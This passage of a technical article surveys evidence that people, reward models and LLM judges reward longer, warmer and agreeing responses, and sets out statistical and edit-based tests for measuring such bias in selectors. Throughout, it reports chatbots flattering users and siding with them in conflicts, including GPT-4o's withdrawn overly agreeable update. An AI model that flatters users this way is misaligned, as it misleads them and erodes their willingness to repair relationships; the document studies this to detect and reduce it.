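| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
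| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated sycophantic advice more highly, and it made them less willing to apologize. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

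Each participant rated only one adviser, so the experiments don't measure pairwise accuracy directly, but the live chat results allow a rough estimate. The confidence interval for the difference in quality ratings is 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 within each group. If the ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. This is close to the accuracy of picking the more agreeable response in Chatbot Arena.

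The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that supported users with one that condemned them. In the live chat, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. The study had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned as much as a liking for support.

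Naveed and Fain compared four versions of their chatbot: the accurate but less popular one, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one and one with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version, and in another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on two emails. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust than the version with no special instructions. This suggests that people rate a chatbot lower for pushing back but not much higher for flattering them more than usual. But each version had only about 50 users per study, so a gain as small as the one in the live chat could easily have gone undetected.

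The version without special instructions was already sycophantic. On a test about language research, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. In everyday use, raters often choose between two chatbots that both agree readily, so there may be little difference in agreement for them to reward.

Some experiments found that sycophancy lowered trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 47 people in the control group followed ChatGPT's answers in all three parts of a task, compared with 29 in the group that received sycophantic answers. That group also reported less trust in language models after the task than before. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on technical problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for alternative ideas, improvement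 in the task and engagement. This evidence is weaker, because the sample was small and the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04.

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. People who follow bad advice on a technical problem can often see that the solution doesn't work, while people who are told they were right in a quarrel get no such correction, at least before they fill in a questionnaire.

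### Praise, competence, warmth and refusals

People could prefer flattering responses because they enjoy praise, take agreement as a sign of competence, or mistake warmth for helpfulness. Negative responses may also lose because many of them are refusals, which would make positive ones look popular by comparison.

There is mixed evidence that more praise wins more approval, especially from the person praised, as one would expect if people enjoy praise. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. But across all claims, the two groups favoured agreement about equally. In PRISM, where people also rated replies to their own prompts, validation phrases had almost no effect on ratings. In Naveed and Fain's studies, extra praise gave the strongly sycophantic chatbot no measurable advantage.

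Obvious praise can reduce trust, as it did when Sun and Wang's chatbot both complimented users and agreed with them. Sun and Wang attribute this to how genuine the chatbot seemed. When it came to agree with users, they saw it as more genuine if it was neutral, but less genuine if it was complimentary.

The idea that people take agreement as a sign of competence has better support. In the live chat, participants gave the sycophantic chatbot higher ratings for trust in its ability, a measure that covers being capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. They also called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the chatbot that criticized them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a chatbot correctly blamed a problem on overfitting, and one participant rated it as unreliable because they still didn't believe that was the cause.

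Users can reasonably treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence that it is accurate. Suppose a user is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a good chatbot is right on 90% and a poor one on 60%, and their errors are independent. The good chatbot agrees with the user when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of questions. The poor one agrees on 56%. If the user initially considers both kinds of chatbot equally likely, one agreement raises the probability of a good chatbot from 50% to 57%, and one disagreement lowers it to 37%. But if a chatbot agrees whatever the user says, its agreement is no evidence of accuracy, and a user who doesn't know that it always agrees will trust it too much.

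Most people can recognize sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. The difference was 2.17 for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness but only 0.46 for excitement, so an excited tone is a weak sign of sycophancy.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with warm and machine-like replies, tone had no significant overall effect on ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return once they corrected for testing several outcomes. Taking the author's side affected all three. The supportive and opposing replies had a similar style because GPT-4o wrote the supportive ones and then rewrote them to argue the opposite. Sun and Wang did find that compliments raised trust by making the chatbot seem more like a person, but compliments are a form of praise, so this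 doesn't show that a friendly manner has the same effect.

LLM judges can confuse warmth with agreement if their instructions encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus then wrote scoring criteria for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judges with these criteria, and separately trained it using judges with criteria for the opposite values.

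After training, 39.9% of the model's responses agreed inappropriately when the criteria emphasized the chosen values, compared with 36.9% when they emphasized the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values, and the largest gap was 6 percentage points, for supportiveness. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result applies only to criteria that can be read as a call for agreement.

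Refusals can explain only part of the tone effect in Chatbot Arena. Suppose that a share r of neutral responses are refusals that always lose, that positive responses are never refusals, and that every other pair is a coin flip. Positive responses then win (1 + r) / 2 of the time. Refusals would have to make up 17% of neutral responses to produce the 58.6% win rate that LMArena found, and 27% to produce the 63.7% for very positive responses. Even among the shorter responses in the clinical comparisons from "Why longer responses win", only about 5% were refusals.

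Refusals could matter more for negative responses, which lost to very positive ones 78.3% of the time. By the same calculation, 57% of the negative responses would have to be refusals to explain the whole difference. Corrections may explain some of the difference, because both of LMArena's examples of negative tone correct the user. If voters dislike corrections, the low win rate of negative responses is partly further evidence that people reward agreement.

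### GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o after finding it "overly flattering or agreeable". Sun and Wang report that the company acknowledged that optimizing for short-term user satisfaction had led to "overly supportive but disingenuous responses". The experiments on personal conflicts show how this could happen. If users' immediate satisfaction is a training signal, a model that takes their side earns higher scores even when its advice is worse.

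The update caused a public backlash, although OpenAI had been optimizing for what users liked. People may enjoy agreement in a single reply but lose patience with a chatbot that praises everything. That would fit Sun and Wang's finding that compliments make agreement seem less genuine. Ratings collected after each reply can't measure this loss of patience.

GPT-4o was already taking users' side before this update. The supportive replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts came from a version released in November 2024, which told the four Reddit posters that they were not in the wrong. Other models often did the same. When the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which Reddit's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

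Style can affect a chatbot's public ranking. LMArena describes xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as known for strong stylistic and emotional appeal. Both fell when LMArena adjusted its ranking for length, formatting, emoji and tone, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Part of Maverick's original position therefore came from features that voters reward in any chatbot.

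The fall doesn't show that voters liked Maverick for its cheerfulness, because the adjustment also covers length, which has by far the largest coefficient. We could estimate how much the cheerful style added by comparing Maverick's rank after adjusting for length and formatting with its rank after also adjusting for emoji and tone. Even then, some of the votes that the adjustment removes may have gone to responses that were both cheerful and better.

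## Testing a learned selector on existing preference pairs

A reward model or LLM judge that often matches people's choices may recognize good responses, or it may mostly follow length and tone. Tests on existing preference pairs help distinguish three possibilities. The selector may use no information beyond length and tone. It may use other information but rely on length and tone about as much as people do. Or it may rely on length and tone more than people do.

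If a selector has learned only to prefer longer and more positive responses, a word count and a tone score could replace it. If it relies on length as much as people do, it shares any mistakes they make by favouring long responses. If it relies on length more than they do, it also makes mistakes that people would not have made.

| Test | What it can detect |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy against each rule on the same pairs | Whether the selector beats the rule, but not how |
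| Rate of agreement with the rule | Possible exaggeration, if the rate is far above people's |
| Accuracy on conflict pairs | Heavy reliance on the rule |
| Correlation of score with length within a prompt | How closely the score follows length, but not whether people's choices do too |
| Accuracy among pairs of similar length | Knowledge beyond length |
| Regression of people's choices on length, tone and the selector's score | Knowledge beyond both rules, and whether the score gives length too much or too little weight |
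| Regression of the selector's own choices on length and tone | Exaggeration, by comparison with people's weights |

### Two selectors with the same accuracy

In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, people chose the longer response in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Those 400 are the length rule's conflict pairs, because the rule picks the longer response and people chose the shorter one. Selectors A and B have the same overall accuracy but get different pairs right.

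| | Length rule | Selector A | Selector B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy where people chose the longer response | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on conflict pairs | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Share of pairs in which it picks the longer response | 100% | 80% | 56% |

Selector A is right on 540 of the 600 pairs and 140 of the 400. Selector B is right on 420 of the 600 and 260 of the 400. In total, each selector is right on 680 pairs.

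Both selectors beat the length rule by 8 points, and a paired interval shows how certain that margin is. A selector and the length rule give different verdicts only where the selector picks the shorter response. Selector A does so in 200 pairs and is right in 140 of them, while the rule is right in the other 60. If b is the number of pairs that only the selector gets right, c the number that only the rule gets right, and n the total, then

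difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n.

For A, b is 140 and c is 60, so the standard error is 1.4 points and the 95% interval for its margin runs from 5.3 to 10.7 points. For B, b is 260 and c is 180, so the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from 3.9 to 12.1. A's margin is more certain because A agrees with the rule on more pairs. Treating each selector's accuracy and the rule's as coming from separate datasets would give a standard error of about 2.1 points for both selectors and hide this difference.

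The formula treats pairs as independent. When several pairs share a prompt, it is safer to resample whole prompts many times and measure how much the margin varies. The positive-tone rule and the fitted baseline need the same comparison, each on the pairs where it favors one response.

### How often the selector agrees with the rule

The agreement rate is the share of decided pairs in which the selector makes the same choice as the rule. For the length rule, this is how often the selector picks the longer response, so measuring it doesn't require human labels. People agree with the rule in 60% of these pairs, which is also the rule's accuracy. Selector A agrees with it in 80%, far more often than people do, and selector B agrees in 56%, slightly less often than people do.

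A selector can favour the longer response about as often as people do, but in different pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared people's and models' choices between plain and rewritten responses. The reward models picked the more sycophantic version about as often as people did, but their choices often differed from people's on individual pairs.

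An agreement rate is hard to interpret without human choices to compare it with. For example, *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to choose the preferred responses. The model picked the longest of five responses for 30.8% of prompts, and the chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. That seems right, but people might have picked the longest response for 25% of these prompts or for 35%, so the figures don't show whether the model exaggerates or understates people's preference for length.

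### Accuracy on conflict pairs

On conflict pairs, where people preferred the shorter response, favoring length doesn't improve the accuracy of either the length rule or a selector that relies on it. Selector A chose the preferred response in 35% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, and usually picked the longer one.

The sum of the two partial accuracies can also show that a selector's choices depend on more than which response is longer. A selector that ignores content and picks the longer response in a random 80% of pairs will be right on 80% of the pairs where people chose the longer response and 20% of the conflict pairs. These add up to 100%, as they would for any other fixed rate. A's accuracies add up to 125% and B's to 135%, so the choices of both depend on something other than which response is longer. That could still be the size of the length gap, if people choose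 the longer response more often when the gap is large.

Zhao and colleagues split their HH-RLHF test pairs this way. The last column below is calculated from their figures, using the 58% of pairs in which people chose the longer response.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | Picks the longer response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
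| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | about 69% |

The two models are equally accurate where people chose the longer response, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the conflict pairs. Gemma's accuracy on those pairs is slightly more than two standard errors below 50%. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can raise its overall accuracy by exploiting length, because this works on most pairs.

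Low accuracy on conflict pairs can also mean that these pairs are harder to judge. A benchmark can reduce this problem by presenting the same content in several styles, as *RM-Bench* (2024) does. Its hard pairs compare a better response in a plain style with a worse one in a more elaborate style. In its easy pairs the better response has the more elaborate style, and in its normal pairs the styles match.

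*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports results on this benchmark for 13 reward models, including the paper's own. On average, the models were right on 86% of the easy pairs, 71% of the normal ones and 45% of the hard ones. Ten of the 13 scored below 50% on the hard pairs. Elaborate style includes markdown formatting as well as length, so the low scores don't come from length alone.

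Conflict-pair accuracy also seems to predict how a reward model affects a chatbot trained with it. *RM-Bench* measured how often each reward model preferred a concise good response to a verbose bad one. When AlpacaEval adjusted its win rates for length, chatbots trained with the reward models that did better on this test tended to gain more or lose less. Reward models that are less swayed by length therefore seem to produce chatbots whose win rates depend less on it, although these reward models may be better in other ways too.

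### Correlation with length and pairs of similar length

A selector that gives scores, such as a reward model, allows a finer test than one that only picks a response, because its scores can be correlated with length. The correlation should be calculated among responses to the same prompt, because a reward model could add 10 points to every response to one prompt without changing which it prefers. If such shifts are larger for prompts that need long answers, a correlation across all responses will overstate the model's reliance on length.

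With two responses per prompt, this correlation uses only the differences within each pair:

r = Σ(ΔL × ΔS) / √[Σ(ΔL²) × Σ(ΔS²)]

Here ΔL is the difference in log length and ΔS is the difference in score. When a prompt has more than two responses, the analyst subtracts the prompt's average score from each score and its average log length from each log length, then correlates the differences.

The correlation between length and reward depends on more than the training data, and the choice of base model can change it considerably. In the HH-RLHF evaluation sets, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found Pearson correlations of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for ordinary reward models built on BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca. PiKA's reward model had a correlation of 0.31 across all prompts, so a linear relationship with length accounted for about a tenth of the variation in its scores.

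Analysts can run the same test on other features. Ye, Zheng and Zhang compared an ordinary reward model's scores on RM-Bench with length, tone and sycophancy, and found a "strong" correlation with length and "non-trivial" correlations with the other two. They trained their own model to avoid such correlations, and its values were near zero for all three. It still scored only 46.9% on the hard pairs, compared with 46.6% for a widely used reward model built on a similar base. A near-zero correlation over a whole dataset therefore can't replace a test on conflict pairs.

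Even a perfect measure of quality could correlate with length, so a high correlation between a selector's scores and length doesn't show that the selector overvalues length. Testing on pairs of similar length partly avoids this problem. If the longer response is at most 10% longer, length is little help in choosing between the two, and any accuracy well above 50% probably comes from something else.

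Suppose 150 of the 1,000 invented pairs meet this condition, and A and B are both right on 65% of them. Both would then be using information other than length, and A's low accuracy on conflict pairs would come from the weight it gives to large length gaps, not from an inability to judge content. With 150 pairs the standard error is about 4 points, so only a large difference between the selectors would be detectable. Responses of similar length may also be closer in quality and so harder to tell apart, so it makes sense to compare selectors with each other on these pairs, not with their own accuracy on the full dataset.

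### A regression test for knowledge beyond both rules

The tests above deal with one rule at a time, and most of them ignore how large the differences are. A regression can take account of length and tone together. It starts with the fitted baseline from "Building the length rule and the positive-tone rule", which predicts people's choices from differences in length and tone. The analyst then adds the difference between the selector's scores:

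P(y₁ chosen) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w_L × ΔL + w_T × ΔT + w_S × ΔS))]

The analyst fits the length-and-tone baseline with and without the selector's score on the same prompts, then compares the two versions' average log loss on held-out prompts. Log loss is −ln of the probability given to the recorded choice. If adding the score lowers the average log loss by more than chance would explain, the score carries information that the baseline lacks.

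The invented example can be worked out by hand using only which response is longer and which one the selector picks, ignoring tone and the selector's score. A prediction based only on the fact that people chose the longer response 60% of the time has an average log loss of 0.673, against 0.693 for a coin flip. People agree with selector A in 540 of the 800 pairs (67.5%) where it picks the longer response, and in 140 of the 200 (70%) where it picks the shorter one. Using these probabilities lowers the log loss to 0.627. For selector B, the corresponding rates are 75% and 59%, and the log loss is 0.613.

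B's picks therefore add more to the length rule than A's do, although the two selectors are equally accurate. These figures come from the same pairs used to estimate the probabilities, so the gains on held-out pairs would be slightly smaller.

The baseline has to model the effect of length well, or the selector will get credit for modeling it better. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. If people's preferences follow a similar curve and the baseline assumes a straight line, a selector that uses only length could still achieve a lower log loss than the baseline. Using log length in the baseline helps, and adding the square of the length difference, with its sign kept, helps further.

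LLM judges usually return a verdict, but there are ways to get a score from them. Maia Polo and colleagues used the probability that a judge assigned to each possible verdict. When they wanted the judge to reason first, they ran it 50 times and counted how often it gave each verdict.

### Reproducing or exaggerating people's reliance

To check whether a selector exaggerates people's preferences for length and tone, the analyst can fit the selector's choices on those two features and compare the weights with people's. In the invented example, which again treats length only as longer or shorter, the length weight is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, for people; ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, for selector A; and ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24, for selector B.

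A selector can have a larger regression weight on length than people do without exaggerating their preference for length, because its choices are usually more consistent than theirs. Inconsistency shrinks all of people's weights, so a selector that valued length and correctness in the same proportion as people, but chose consistently, would have larger weights on both. A fairer comparison includes a measure of quality, such as correctness, in the regression and compares the selector's ratio of length weight to quality weight with people's.

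Another way to compare the selector with people is to regress people's choices on both the selector's score and response length. The weight on length shows whether the score needs adjusting. A positive weight means that people favour length more than the score does, and a negative weight means that they favour it less. A weight near zero means that the selector favours length about as much as people do.

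A rough calculation suggests that A and B could be using the same information about content and differ only in how much they favour length. Suppose that, for B, the longer response's score minus the shorter one's is normally distributed, with the same spread whether people chose the longer response or the shorter one. Adding 0.76 standard deviations to B's score for the longer response in every pair would then make B right on 90% of the pairs where people chose the longer response and 35% of the conflict pairs, just like A.

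| Bonus for the longer response, in standard deviations | Picks the longer response | Accuracy | Length weight left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (selector B) | 56% | 68% | +0.34 |
| 0.38 | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 0.76 (selector A) | 80% | 68% | −0.35 |

The length bonus that best predicts people's choices is half the size of A's. By this standard, A gives length too much weight and B gives it too little, which is why their accuracies are equal. If the regression used A's picks instead of its scores, the length weight would be only −0.06, with a standard error of 0.09, and would not show that A overweights length.

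People chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, but the best predictor of their choices picks it in 69%, because the longer response is more likely to be preferred when the content leaves the choice uncertain. It is therefore normal for a learned selector to pick the longer response somewhat more often than people do.

The same calculation suggests that the reward models in Zhao and colleagues' test favoured length only slightly more than the labels warranted. Given how well each model distinguishes the two groups of pairs, the Qwen model would be most accurate if it picked the longer response in about 64% of pairs, and it did so in about 65%. The figures are also close for the Gemma model, at 67% and 69%, even though it did worse than chance on conflict pairs. These results are only a rough guide because the calculation assumes a normal distribution and treats every length gap alike.

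Maia Polo and colleagues applied a regression of this kind to six LLM judges, using 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 2,780 rated responses from BigGen Bench. They started with 47 features and merged overlapping ones into groups. They measure each gap as how far a judge's score departs from what people's preferences would predict, per standard deviation of the feature.

The gap for length was negative for every judge on both datasets, ranging from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. The judges may still have favoured longer responses, but less than people did. On Chatbot Arena they also undervalued creative and engaging responses and overvalued bold text. The gap for positive sentiment on BigGen Bench was also negative, from −0.12 to −0.31, but it is hard to interpret because the sentiment measures overlap.

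This contradicts the common view that LLM judges overvalue length. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4-Turbo, the main judge in AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval adjusts for length on the assumption that the judge favours long responses too much. They suggest the disagreement arises because AlpacaEval's approach compares whole chatbots, while theirs compares individual responses. For technical questions alone, the gaps were no longer statistically significant, but the sample was also smaller.

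Bharadwaj and colleagues found the opposite for length. Their LLM judges preferred verbose responses more than people did, and length was one of the two features with the largest disagreement. The judges also picked the more sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about 50%. The results on length may conflict because the pairs differ. In natural pairs, the longer response often has more content, which people may reward more than judges do. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs by rewriting a response to be wordier, which adds little for people to value.

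Averaged over the paper's five features (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes this as the model relying on the features nearly three times as much as people do. The signs differ, however, so on these pairs the model tended to give higher scores to responses with features that people slightly disliked, rather than exaggerating a preference that people share.

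### Limits of existing pairs

The most informative pairs are often scarce. In the invented dataset, A's accuracy on the 400 conflict pairs has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is small enough. But a positive-tone rule that decides half of the pairs and is right on 60% of those has only 200 conflict pairs. If the two rules' errors are independent, people chose the response that was both shorter and less positive in only about 80 pairs. A selector's accuracy on those 80 would have a standard error of up to 5.6 points. Collecting extra labels for likely conflict pairs is cheaper than enlarging the whole dataset, but the analyst must then weight the results to match the original mix of pairs.

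Wrong labels also tend to be more common among the conflict pairs. Suppose people mislabel 15.4% of pairs, the rate behind the 85% ceiling in "How often the two rules match recorded preferences", and their errors are unrelated to length. If they record the longer response as better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, they must actually prefer it in about 645. They mislabel about 99 of these, which become conflict pairs, and about 55 of the other 355.

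Slips then make up 25% of the 400 conflict pairs but only 9% of the other 600, where the recorded choice was the longer response. A selector that always picked the response people really preferred would therefore score 75% on the conflict pairs and 91% on the others. It would appear to favour length, but the 16-point gap would come entirely from slips. Labelling the conflict pairs repeatedly would show how many of them are slips.

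A gain in log loss may still come from another surface feature. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a popular training set for reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used a list or similar structure, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. A selector could therefore pass the regression test by learning to count bullet points. Adding headings, lists and bold text to the baseline accounts for this formatting, but no set of features is complete. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that high-quality reward models favoured the styles of particular chatbots, which simple counts would probably miss.

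The regression weights also describe associations, not causes. If longer responses tend to be more complete and the regression has no measure of completeness, the length weight will include part of the effect of completeness, both for people and for the selector. A selector's length weight could match people's because its scores depend on completeness, as their choices do, or because its scores depend on word count and the weights happen to coincide. Maia Polo and colleagues give the same warning about their results, since they did not change any response to see how the verdict would change.

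Finally, the results hold only for responses like those in the dataset, but training and best-of-N selection can favour kinds of response that are rare there. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of responses can show in general whether an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model eliminated it or moved it to another feature. In one experiment, reward models' scores had no correlation with length on the test set, but the bias returned under best-of-N selection for three of the four models.

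## Testing a selector with edited responses and larger pools

Editing a response can help show whether a selector favors length itself or something that tends to come with it, such as completeness. If a reward model scores a padded copy higher than the original, extra information can't be the reason, because the padding adds none. A second test has the selector choose from a large pool of candidates, where extremely long or cheerful responses are more common than in existing pairs.

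### An edit test

The test starts with ordinary prompts and responses. An editor, usually a language model, writes up to four new versions of each response. The table shows four edits of the 22-word reply about 1900 from the start of "Preference data, selectors and the two simple rules".

| Edit | New version | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pad without adding information | "No, 1900 was not a leap year. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, and because 1900 is not divisible by 400, it was not a leap year." | 38 |
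| Shorten without losing information | "No. Years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400, and 1900 isn't." | 14 |
| Make warmer, with the same facts | "No, but happily the rule is simple: years divisible by 100 are leap years only if divisible by 400, and 1900 isn't!" | 22 |
| Make cooler, with the same facts | "No. That is incorrect: years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, and 1900 is not." | 22 |

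Both tone edits keep the original length because warm phrases usually add words, and a selector that favours length would otherwise seem to favour warmth.

People then check each pair of versions, judging whether both make the same claims, whether either sounds unnatural, and which is longer or warmer. The analyst drops the pairs that fail and reports how many failed.

One way to measure how an edit affects the selector is to have it choose between the edited response and the original. The other is to compare the response with a different answer to the same prompt, before and after the edit, and count how often the selector's choice changes.

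The direct comparison and the flip rate can give very different results. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any padded response. The direct comparison detects this bias because the padded version beats the original 100% of the time, however small the bonus. The flip rate measures how often the bias changes the choice between two different answers. If the score gap between those answers is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, padding one of them changes the choice only if it was behind by less than 0.1, which happens in 4% of pairs.

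A second group of people should choose among the same responses as the selector, without knowing which ones were edited. Comparing their choices with the selector's shows whether the selector overvalues padding or only reproduces a human preference for it.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested seven selectors in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected responses with a particular feature, removed the feature from a copy of each, and checked how often each selector chose the original. Each figure below comes from 200 pairs, so its standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points.

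| Selector | Exclamation marks | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 77.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 28.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 34.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 38.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |

The first two selectors are language models acting as judges, and the other three are reward models. Both judges strongly favoured all three features, while the reward models often preferred the plainer version. So selectors don't all err in the same direction on tone. The figures don't show how large the preferences are, or whether people would have made the same choices on these pairs.

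Zhang and colleagues also planted a known bias in a reward model's training data. They added pairs, equal to 0.7% of the original data, in which only the preferred response had bold text. The bold version's win rate in the edit test rose from 57.5% to 88%, so an edit test can detect a bias introduced by a tiny share of the training data.

### When an edit changes more than intended

Language models often make unrequested changes when they edit a response. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos no matter what it was told to change. A selector that penalizes typos may therefore choose the padded version of a response that contained them, even if length doesn't affect its choice.

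One remedy is to have the same editor write a neutral paraphrase of the original, keeping its length and tone. The selector then compares the padded version with this paraphrase instead of the original. Since the editor rewrote both versions, typos should be corrected in both. The paraphrase helps less when padding itself has side effects, such as clumsier sentences.

Another remedy is to have the editor write both a padded and a shortened version of each response. If the selector simply favors the editor's prose, both versions will tend to beat the original. If it favors length, the padded version will win and the shortened one will lose.

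Suppose the padded versions win 70% of the time and the shortened ones 40%, which are +0.85 and −0.41 on the log-odds scale. If rewriting adds the same amount to both, and length raises the first by as much as it lowers the second, then rewriting contributes 0.22 and length 0.63. Length alone would give the longer version a win rate of about 65% rather than 70%.

Zhang and colleagues only removed features from responses. Clumsy removals could have raised the original's win rate, but they can't explain why FsfairX chose the version without emoji 85% of the time.

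### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues deal with unwanted changes by rewriting each response twice. To test length, the editor lengthens a short response and then shortens the result, or shortens a long response and then lengthens the result. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original.

Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives y the feature, and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that removes it. The effect of the feature on one response is

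δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks the feature

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has it.

The average of δ over all responses estimates how much the feature itself changes the score.

The method is exact if the editor's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. An editor that always corrects typos meets the first condition, because both rewrites then have correct spelling.

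To check the method, Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affected its score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole dataset, the effect estimated from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, but the effect estimated from a single rewrite did not.

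They then tested several leading reward models. The double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than simply comparing the average scores of long and short responses, but larger effects for positive sentiment than the same kind of comparison. They suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from the simple comparison, which mixes the effect of length with the effects of other differences between long and short responses.

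The paper lists the scores that the reward model ArmoRM gave to some randomly sampled responses. The table gives the average effects calculated from these scores. The length samples come from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and the sentiment samples from HH-RLHF.

| Change | Responses | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 8 | +0.019 | +0.002 |
| More positive | 10 | +0.016 | +0.020 |

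The longer version scored higher for all eight answers with the single rewrite, but for only five with the double rewrite. One answer, about wrapping things in aluminium foil, scored 0.079 originally, 0.095 when lengthened and 0.104 when shortened again, so GPT-4o's rewriting had raised the score rather than the extra length. Eight answers are too few to establish a general result, but they show that a single rewrite can make an effect of rewriting look like an effect of length.

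The sentiment result is harder to interpret because some rewrites changed the facts. In a reply about what a criminal justice degree can do, GPT-4o changed "is able to" to "is unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. Another rewrite called bouillabaisse a disappointing example of a seafood soup. These two replies account for 61% of the average effect in the table. The double rewrite can't remove an error like this, because the unhelpful claim appears only in the negative version. GPT-4o was instructed to change the sentiment, which covers what a reply claims as well as how it sounds. To test tone, the instruction should be to make the same claims in a warmer or cooler manner, and people should check that the editor complied.

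The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### People and models on the same edits

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare models' judgments with people's. They edited responses to be longer, more structured, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer, using 100 prompts for each type of edit. For sycophancy, the prompts expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the same pairs.

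The study reports skew, the share of pairs in which a selector chooses the edited version, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

On average, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The reward models' preference for length was mild, and most of the gap came from people's preference for shorter versions. For technical language, the figures were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much.

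Only the LLM judges chose the version edited to be more sycophantic much more often than people did. Replacing a reward model with a judge could therefore introduce a bias towards sycophancy.

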